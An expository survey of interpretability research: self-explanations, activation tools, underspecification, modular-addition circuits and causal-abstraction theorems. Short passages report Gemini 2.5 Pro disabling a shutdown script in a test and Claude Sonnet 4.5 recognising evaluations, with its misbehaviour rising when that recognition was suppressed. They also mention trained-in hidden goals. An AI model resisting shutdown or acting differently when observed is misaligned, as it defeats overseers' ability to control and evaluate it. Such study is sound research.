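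A model's explanations of its own answers seem to help people predict it less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of about 15 questions in 700, which may be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations that mostly raise users' confidence could do harm if the aim is to help them predict a model. The language models that made the same predictions improved by 15 to 30 percentage points on average, and the weaker one gained more. The models agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human readers in this task.

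### Testing whether a look inside improves the predictions

The model wrote all the explanations in these studies. The same test also works for tools that read a network's activations, and in August 2026 it produced some of the best evidence for the prediction view.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects odd behaviour from ordinary conversations with language models. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The model's explanation gave the range of results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The program's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and these names led to the mistake. It occurred in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

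An automated investigator ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, producing a large set of claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour", some true and some false. A separate language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the claims using either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools. One tool answers questions about activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third is a sparse autoencoder with a label for each feature.

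None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and three families of predictor, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

This is a good reason to doubt that reading activations helps with such questions, but it counts less against the causal abstraction view, because the test did not include interchange interventions. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change any activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment itself. The same kinds of tools have also helped investigators find hidden goals that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because such goals appear in the activations as ideas that don't fit the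 conversation.

### Judging interpretability by its practical use

Some researchers who spent years studying activations now also judge their work by what it lets people do. Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now wants to test each project on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for something people will need to do with future ones. One example is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

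The argument rests partly on the team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and made them better at reproducing activations, but could not tell how much the smaller error mattered. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder's features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

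The team also advises trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and was told that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This input counterfactual confirmed their explanation, and they did not have to examine the model's activations.

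Yet the main example in Google DeepMind's essay involves changing a network's internals. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a direction in its activations related to this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the same case to argue that simple methods can beat complex ones. The practical argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the prediction view. A description of the internals has to lead to a measurable result, but researchers may have to alter the internals to get it.

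A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that asking for practical results steers people away from deep discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if researchers keep only the methods that beat simpler ones at a task, they select for performance and may lose understanding. Google DeepMind's essay partly anticipates this, because researchers can meet its standard by making a prediction that could turn out false. But a theory that yields no such prediction for many years would still fail, and the commenter wants to protect that sort of work.

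### What an explanation adds to running the network

The main objection to the prediction view is that nobody needs an explanation to answer an input counterfactual, since, as Karvonen and colleagues admit of their own test, "one could simply run the counterfactual". If only correct predictions mattered, the best explanation of a network would be the network itself. Chen and colleagues noticed this in 2023, so they required that people be able to use the explanation, which rules out a list of the weights.

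So an explanation must offer something that running the network does not, and one possibility is compression. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with short descriptions, as Lillicrap and Kording do. They add that a short description is not enough, since a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. Someone who holds the prediction view can accept all this. The prediction "It will get the range wrong when the parameter names suggest a range" is short, and it covers many programs that nobody has yet shown to Gemma.

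Testing predictions on new inputs may also fall short because nobody knows how to run some input counterfactuals. To find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, we would need an input that the model takes for real use but that is otherwise identical, and we may not be able to write one. Karvonen and colleagues regard their experiment as practice for cases like this, where no one can check the answer. In these cases the prediction view loses one of its main attractions, which is that its claims are easy to test.

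### The same outputs from a different mechanism

Two systems can produce the same outputs through different steps, as two sorting algorithms do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that only predicts the network's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps, and they think interpretability researchers should want the second.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how easily a replacement model can predict a network's outputs without computing them the way the network does. The example is a transcoder, which researchers use as an easier-to-read replacement for part of a network. They train it to turn a layer's input into the layer's output while keeping most of its own units at zero, in the hope that its units will show how the layer works.

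Olah's layer takes a list of numbers, most of them zero, and outputs their absolute values. Two ReLU units per number are enough, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and a transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a new unit, absent from the original layer, that responded to this list and output all of it at once. This unit helped the transcoder by letting it handle the repeated list with one active unit instead of three.

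A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are only three numbers and none is negative, so the original layer just copies them. The replacement has a memorising unit

*m* = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − 2)

and a unit for each number, such as *f*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − ½*x*<sub>2</sub> − ½*x*<sub>3</sub>). Each output is the number's own unit plus *m*.

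| Input | Original layer | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 |

If the test data contain only the repeated list and lists with a single nonzero number, the replacement gets a perfect score. Anyone who studied the replacement would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised (1, 1, 1).

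In the last row, lowering the first number slightly should change only the first output, but in the replacement it changes all three. To fix this, Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, and the memorising unit disappeared. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and it does not show how often transcoders mislead people about real language models. A transcoder also replaces only one step of the computation at a time, which limits how far it can depart from the original.

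Someone who holds the prediction view could cite this example as support, because testing more counterfactual inputs revealed the mistake. That check works in a one-layer network, but in a deep network a later layer's inputs are activations. Testing that layer the same way requires either changing the activations directly or finding inputs to the whole network that produce the ones needed.

The two circuits for hierarchical equality are a harder case for this view, because they give the same output on every input. The best reply is that a wrong account of the mechanism will mislead only people who change the internals or go beyond the inputs they have tested.

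How convincing this reply is depends on what people do with the network. It is convincing for a network that sorts X-rays from one hospital and that nobody plans to modify. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose language model, whose users keep sending it questions unlike any in the tests, though it would take experiments to find out whether knowing its internal variables improves predictions on those questions. The researchers who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its activations, so they needed to know that the direction they subtracted represented the model's recognition of a test and not, say, its reluctance to do harm, since removing either could have raised the rate of misbehaviour.

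## Does the way a network was trained settle how it works?

The full training record of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would in principle settle what the model does when researchers change its activations. But to get the answer from the record, they would have to retrain the model and run the same experiments on the copy.

People who explain a network by its training usually mean the training recipe, because it is short enough to understand. A recipe settles a question about a finished network only if the answer is the same for all the networks the recipe is likely to produce. Researchers can check this by training many networks with the same recipe but different random seeds and comparing them.

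### A hundred versions of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT weights and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

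On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of sentences that use the same words but swap the subject and object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

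The training recipe did determine some of the results. None of the models scored above 4% on passive sentences, where the correct answer was that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". Someone who had trained the first 99 models could confidently predict that the last one would fail on passives, but not how it would do on swaps.

These scores show that the models differ internally, but not how. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did well on such sentences used grammatical features, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered list of words. The paper also describes a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. This suggests that small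 random differences led the models to two distinct solutions rather than to different points on a single scale.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure then doesn't select for networks that also do well on other kinds of data.

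Their simplest example is an epidemic. Infected people pass on a disease at a rate *β* and stay infectious for *D* days on average. At first almost nobody is immune, so the number of cases grows at the rate

*β* − 1/*D*.

We can estimate this difference from the first weeks of data, but not *β* or *D* separately. We can therefore choose two pairs of values for *β* and *D* that fit the same early data and compare what follows from each pair.

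| *β* per day | *D* in days | Early growth per day | Share infected at the peak | Early growth if *β* is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 5% | −0.15 |

If people halved their contacts at the start, the epidemic in the top row would slow down and the one in the bottom row would die out. A program that fits *β* and *D* to the early data will return one pair or the other depending on where it starts searching, and the fit doesn't show which pair is right.

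D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

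In another of their experiments, 100 versions of BERT rated how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, their scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the versions differed widely in whether they rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between each version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

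All these models are old and small by current standards, though D'Amour and colleagues included a larger classifier trained on far more images. Its versions varied less than the smaller classifier's on pixelated photographs but more on photographs with altered contrast, so greater scale did not remove the problem.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers usually notice underspecification when networks give different answers to unusual inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can also learn different algorithms for a task they all get right. The task was modular addition. Their networks added numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 58, like the hours on a clock.

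An ordinary clock face with twelve numbers is enough to explain the two algorithms they found. To add 1 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds their angles. The number 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, so the sum is at 120°, where 4 is. The network has to multiply to do this, because

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers instead. The midpoints between 1 and 3, between 0 and 4, and between 7 and 9 all lie on the same line through the centre of the clock, at 60°, and each pair adds up to 4 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles,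 with the numbers in a different order on each.

The algorithms also give different scores to a possible answer *c*. With *w* = 2π*k*/59, where the whole number *k* sets the order of the numbers on the circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor lowers a Pizza network's confidence in its answer when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues edited this network and one that seemed to use the Clock algorithm, keeping only the three main circles in each. The Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

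Zhong and colleagues could push networks towards either algorithm by changing the attention rate, a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how far a network can vary the attention it gives to each number. Low rates mostly produced Pizzas and high rates mostly produced Clocks, and wider networks needed a higher rate to become Clocks. The experiment partly supports explaining a network by its training, since someone who knew the attention rate and the width, which are both part of the training recipe, could often predict the algorithm. The random starting weights can matter too, they add. Many of their networks used neither algorithm, and only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

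### One algorithm under the differences

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the published Clock and Pizza networks and reached the opposite conclusion. They examined whole groups of neurons rather than single ones. In a typical group, each neuron's input before the ReLU step is close to

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*),

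where *φ* and *ψ* are constants for that neuron. They proved that if *φ* and *ψ* are always equal, the group only carries the sum of the two numbers' positions on the circle, which is what the Pizza algorithm uses. If *φ* and *ψ* are independent, the group keeps the two positions separate. Neither case gives a Clock.

In the supposed Clock network, two dimensions described more than 99% of the variation in such a group, as they did in the Pizza network. The clear exception was a design that receives the two numbers side by side, without first adding or mixing them, and it kept the positions separate. So the recipe makes some difference even by this measure.

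This is good evidence that the two published networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. But it comes from looking at activations, and similar activations do not guarantee similar responses to a change. The same edit to the circles had left one network perfect and the other with errors, though this compares only two networks, and they might differ only in degree.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for agreement at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 11 has remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 4. The first condition allows 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the second allows 1, 5 and 9, so the number must be 5.

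McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar with rougher clues. Each neuron is active for a set of evenly spaced possible answers, and the spacing depends on the neuron's frequency, the *k* in the formulas above. The correct answer is the one that gets the most support from all the frequencies together. According to their theorem, with 59 possible answers, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. With 5,900 possible answers, eight are enough.

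McCracken and colleagues tested their theory on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the neurons' actual inputs with the wave patterns the theory predicts, accuracy usually stayed the same. This is a stronger test than comparing activations, because it changes the network and checks the result. They also accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could be different ways to carry out the shared algorithm, much as two programs can search a maze in the same order but store their lists differently.

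Whether the networks work the same way depends on how detailed the description is. We can predict from the shared algorithm that a network will become less sure of its answers if one of its frequencies is removed, but not which frequencies it has, because these vary between runs. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network used 3, 17 and 44, so erasing the circle for 17 would affect it but not a network that had never learned that frequency. If the training recipe determines only the shared algorithm, it does not determine whether erasing a particular circle would affect the network.

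*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) has a definition that makes the level explicit. Two networks share an interpretation if the same program is a causal abstraction of both. They may then share a coarse program and differ on a more detailed one. (More than one program may also fit a single network, which is a separate difficulty.)

### Circuits in networks that differ only in seed

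*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange interventions to measure how many parts of a network carry the information for an answer. This measure, called circuit size, is the number of parts in the smallest set for which the interventions succeed more often than some threshold.

They applied this to 30 recurrent networks that had learned to determine with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. With a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

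They also tested five language models with the GPT-2 architecture, all trained with the same recipe and differing only in their seeds. The models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the answer is "Mary". By one standard of success, two attention heads were enough in all five models. With a threshold of 95%, some models needed two heads and others three. In one model, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training.

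These are direct measurements of internal counterfactuals that a single training recipe did not determine. However, circuits of different sizes can implement the same algorithm. If a head succeeds slightly less often, the model can end up using three heads instead of two, with no change in what the heads do.

Comparing circuits part by part can be misleading even within a single network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) trained ten small transformers that could find an answer either by looking it up in the prompt or from memory. Repeated searches for the circuit behind one method found sets that shared only 79% of their connections, yet each set worked almost perfectly in place of another. Circuits for the two methods shared 21% and could not replace each other. Testing whether circuits can replace each other is therefore a better way to tell if they work the same way than comparing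 their parts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of a single task often fail this test, so a network may not have a single mechanism for each task.

### Do capable models represent the world in the same way?

Other researchers compare the activation patterns that whole models produce for the same inputs. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models represent things more and more alike as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence "already overwhelming" but adds that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. If the hypothesis is right, many details of architecture and training have little effect on how a capable model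 represents its inputs.

The strength of the evidence depends on how one measures similarity. Similarity scores can rise just because the models are larger or because researchers compare more layers. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the trend mostly disappeared for measures of overall similarity. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs are closest to one another, but not about how close they are (findings summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues think the correction itself may have removed the trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

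Some of the similarity between networks does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, while untrained models with random weights averaged 0.864. The trained models were also more alike in how they represent the input than in how they process it into an answer.

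Two models can represent something identically even though only one of them uses it, as with the gates B1 and D1 in the two circuits for hierarchical equality.

Networks that differ only in their random seeds probably do have much in common. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the parts of four such models respond to different patterns in text and found "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure. But one feature of the map, which seems related to spacing, developed differently in two of the four.

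### The same question in biology

In a 1961 article, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August. Shorter days had made the bird ready to migrate, and cold air had passed over the area that day. The migration also has an evolutionary cause. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so selection favoured birds that left. Mayr called the short days and the cold air proximate causes, and the history of selection an ultimate cause.

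He thought biology needs both. To predict whether the warbler would still leave after a month under artificial light, we have to know how its body responds to light. Knowing that its ancestors would have starved if they had stayed is not enough.

Kevin Laland and other biologists have since objected that the two kinds of cause are harder to separate than Mayr thought, because what animals do affects which traits selection favours. Training is similar. The slope of the loss at each step depends on the current weights, so how a network works now affects how it will work later.

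Philosophers also disagree about how much selection explains. Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that it explains why a population is made up of individuals with a certain trait, but not why any particular individual has the trait. He compared selection to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but it doesn't explain why one of the children, Sam, can, as lessons from Sam's parents and teachers might.

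Karen Neander replied in 1988 that Sober had overlooked the way selection builds on its own results. When selection spreads a useful change through a population, a later change is more likely to occur in an individual that already has the earlier one. Selection is therefore part of why individuals with complicated traits, such as eyes, come to exist.

Sober's argument fits an engineer who trains 100 versions of BERT and keeps the ten that do best on swapped sentences. Her test explains why all ten do fairly well, but why a particular one does well depends on its random starting weights and the order in which it saw the examples. Gradient descent is closer to Neander's description, since it changes a single network repeatedly, with each step starting from the result of the last. So the loss and the data help explain why a particular network has its abilities. But explaining where the abilities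 came from doesn't tell us what will happen if we change a particular part of the network, just as a complete history of how eyes evolved would not tell a surgeon what will happen if she cuts a particular muscle.

### What only the training history can answer

Knowing how a network works does not reveal its history either. Suppose gradient descent produces a network, and someone then types the same weights into another computer by hand. Every input or internal counterfactual has the same answer for both networks, but only the trained one would have been different without a certain document in its training data.

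People often have good reasons to ask about a network's history. An author may want to know whether a model would have written a certain paragraph if it had not been trained on her book. An engineer may want to know whether a fault came from an unlucky random seed or would recur in most new training runs. Saphra asks whether a structure is left over from an early stage of training. Studying the finished network more closely will not answer any of these questions.

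The table lists what someone could work out from the training recipe alone, from the full training record, and from a tested model of how the finished network works.

| Question | Training recipe | Full training record | Model of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input counterfactual:** what would this network output on another ordinary input? | Usually, because networks from one recipe mostly agree on such inputs | Yes, by repeating the training and running the network | Yes, if the model covers that kind of input |
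| **Input counterfactual:** what would it output on an unusual input? | Only where networks from the recipe agree, as on BERT's passive sentences | Yes, by repeating the training and running the network | Only if the model still holds for that input |
| **Internal counterfactual:** what would it output if someone changed its activations or weights? | Only where the answer is the same for all networks from the recipe | Yes, by repeating the training and making the change | Yes, for changes to the variables in the model |
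| **Training counterfactual:** what would a different recipe usually produce? | Yes, by training several networks with the new recipe, and sometimes from theory | Yes, in the same way, because the record includes the recipe | No |
| **Training counterfactual:** how would this particular network have turned out after one change to its training? | No, only what would happen on average | Yes, by repeating the training with that change, or approximately from an influence estimate | No |

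## Can too many simpler models pass the intervention test?

A tested model of how a network works can predict effects of changes that the training recipe alone does not determine. But passing the test means little if almost any model could pass it. Philosophers raised this worry about computation in general decades ago, and in 2025 it was stated as a theorem about neural networks.

### Rocks and walls as computers

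In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computer that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so if we label its first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, the rock has run the program. In 1992 John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, if running a program only takes some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules that matches the program's steps.

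The labels describe only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if it had started in state B or if the program had received a different input. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in cases that did not arise. He also required each part of the program's state to correspond to its own part of the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that many philosophers assumed causal and counterfactual conditions like these would stop the argument.

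Causal abstraction includes both conditions. But Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the two conditions are not enough if researchers can use any alignment map.

### A theorem that fits any algorithm to any network

According to the theorem, which has five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task if the alignment map is unrestricted. The theorem covers interventions that use values some input produces, which are the ones researchers normally use.

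1. Someone could list all the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is big enough. Its layers have a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that suits the algorithm, and at least one unit to spare in each layer.
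5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Texts satisfy the first, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if it calculates with exact real numbers. A ReLU step can break the second assumption by turning different negative totals into zero. But when the team ran 1,280,000 inputs through a trained equality network, no two inputs gave the same activations. The third assumption can fail because some language models can never output certain words, whatever their activations, but this seems to be rare.

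The proof goes layer by layer and uses a trick that is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units that copy them. It outputs yes if the hidden units sum to more than 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

A contrived algorithm for the same task copies the first input into a variable *V*, then compares *V* with the first input before answering. It gives the correct answer if the two match and the wrong one if they differ. In an ordinary run they always match, so the algorithm is always right. The network makes no such comparison, and if we align *V* with the first hidden unit, the algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer in only 12 of the 16 combinations of base and source.

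To make the algorithm pass, we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The alignment map translates the activations on each input into that input's number written twice, so the activations on (1, 0) become (3, 3). We align *V* with the first number in the pair. Copying that number from a different source gives a mixed pair, such as (3, 1), that no input produces. We can still choose which activations a mixed pair translates back into, so we can pick ones that make the network give the answer we want.

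| Base | Source | Pair after copying | Algorithm's answer | Activations we choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | yes | 5, 5 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | yes | 5, 6 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | no | −5, −5 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 4 | no | −5, −6 |

Once we have chosen activations for all twelve mixed pairs, the silly algorithm passes all 16 tests, but only because we worked out its answer in each case and wrote that answer into the map.

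The general proof does the same with a list of inputs that may be infinite. Because every layer keeps all the information about the input, a single coordinate can identify the whole input, as each number does in the example. The third assumption guarantees that some activations produce the answer we want. No list, even an infinite one, can contain all the real numbers, so there are always unused activations to choose from.

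### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

A map may exist that nobody can find, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried three kinds of map on a hierarchical equality network with three layers of 16 units. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged. The linear map is essentially a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a neural network whose steps can each be undone.

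The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, the circuit that compares both pairs fitted the first layer well and the third much less well, which seemed to show where the comparisons take place. With the non-linear map, the circuit fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so that evidence disappeared. The non-linear map also reached an accuracy above 80% on a network whose weights were still random.

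Results for language models were similar. The task, called indirect object identification, was to complete sentences like the earlier one in which John gives a bag to Mary. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses this order to choose the answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smaller models never learned the task, but the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size almost perfectly. It fitted the two smaller models better before training than after.

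The theorem doesn't cover these fits, because it assumes that the network solves the task. When the base and the source are the same sentence, copying changes nothing, so an untrained model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. An algorithm that solves the task therefore can't be an exact abstraction of an untrained model, no matter which map is used. The high scores come from pairs of different sentences, where the map can perform computation that the model can't.

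The theorem shows that a false algorithm can pass the intervention test on a network that does its task perfectly, but it doesn't show that anyone would find the map needed to pass. The experiments show that gradient descent can find maps that perform the computation themselves. With the untrained models, though, researchers could have noticed the problem by running the models without any intervention.

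Gradient descent also failed to find some maps. For an algorithm that stores the first object itself, the score on the trained equality network stayed around 50%, and never rose above 55% even on the 1,280,000 examples used to fit the map. When the map was fitted to only 1,000 examples, the score on those examples rose above 99%, probably because the map was complicated enough to memorise them. Reversible networks failed to learn the required maps only for this algorithm, although Geiger, Harding and Icard state the failure without that restriction.

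Measurements of the trained network suggest why this map is so hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same answer were about 270 times closer together than the closest inputs with different answers. In the raw inputs, they were only twice as close. So the third layer still carries all the information about the first object, but partly as tiny differences, and the theorem holds however small those differences are.

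### Several explanations of the same network

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Hierarchical equality gives a simple example of competing algorithms. If each of the four objects is a 0 or a 1, the answer is yes exactly when the number of 1s is even. A circuit can therefore compare the first object with the second, the third or the fourth, then compare the remaining two, and then compare the results. These three circuits give the same output on all sixteen inputs.

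Interventions can distinguish between these circuits in the small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand. The activations in its first layer are all zero for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The first and third objects match only in the first of these inputs, so the layer can't have a variable for whether they match. The theorem doesn't apply to this network because different inputs produce the same activations.

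Now suppose each hidden layer gets four extra units that only copy the inputs and don't affect the output. Different inputs then produce different activations in each layer, so the theorem applies. Each of the three circuits now passes under some alignment map, even though the network computes its output exactly as before.

Having several explanations for a network isn't always a problem. Bubble sort has correct descriptions at several levels of detail, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. Different circuits can also be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Multiple explanations become a problem when they contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case from published research in which two teams studying the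 same task proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same network. Both explanations seemed valid, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between them.

### What interventionism allows

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a pure interventionist has no reason to reject a contrived map. Woodward requires an explanation to let us answer what-if questions correctly, and the map for the silly algorithm does. With it, we can set *V* to either value and correctly predict the network's output, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard even suggest reading the theorem positively, as a recipe for controlling a network through any algorithm we choose.

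This recipe is flawed, however, because to build the map we had to know beforehand that the network answers yes when its activations are (5, 5). So we learn nothing about the network from the silly algorithm beyond what we needed to know to build the map. Woodward's account, as it stands, doesn't require that we learn anything from an explanation beyond what we used to construct it.

Researchers can recode a network's variables reversibly, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction of the original network carries over to the recoded one. More interventions of the same kind therefore won't show which variables the network itself uses, and researchers need some further reason to prefer one coding to another.

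### Allowing only linear maps

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This rules out the silly algorithm. When we copy *V* from (1, 0) into the run on (0, 0), the sum of the hidden units has to rise to turn the answer into yes. The same is true when we copy *V* from (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0). Under a linear map, the two copies change the hidden units by exactly opposite amounts, so they can't both raise the sum.

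One reason to expect linear codes is that a layer can easily use information that lies along a direction, since it multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights and adds up the results. The experiments on the 410-million-weight Pythia model also give some support. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress in training, while the most complicated map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues were inclined to treat this as evidence for linear codes but admitted that they could not justify the inference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

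The restriction to linear maps rests on an assumption about how networks store information. This assumption doesn't follow from interventionism and may be wrong for some networks. For example, Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks used a vector's size to encode a symbol's position, so they would fail a linear test even though their variables have real effects. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether linear maps from brain activity to models are too permissive or too restrictive.

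Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also be too permissive for language models. In a simplified version of their opening thought experiment, a language model has an activation *g* that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, but *g* affects nothing. Another activation, *n*, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. Someone proposes the absurd hypothesis that the model uses a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman".

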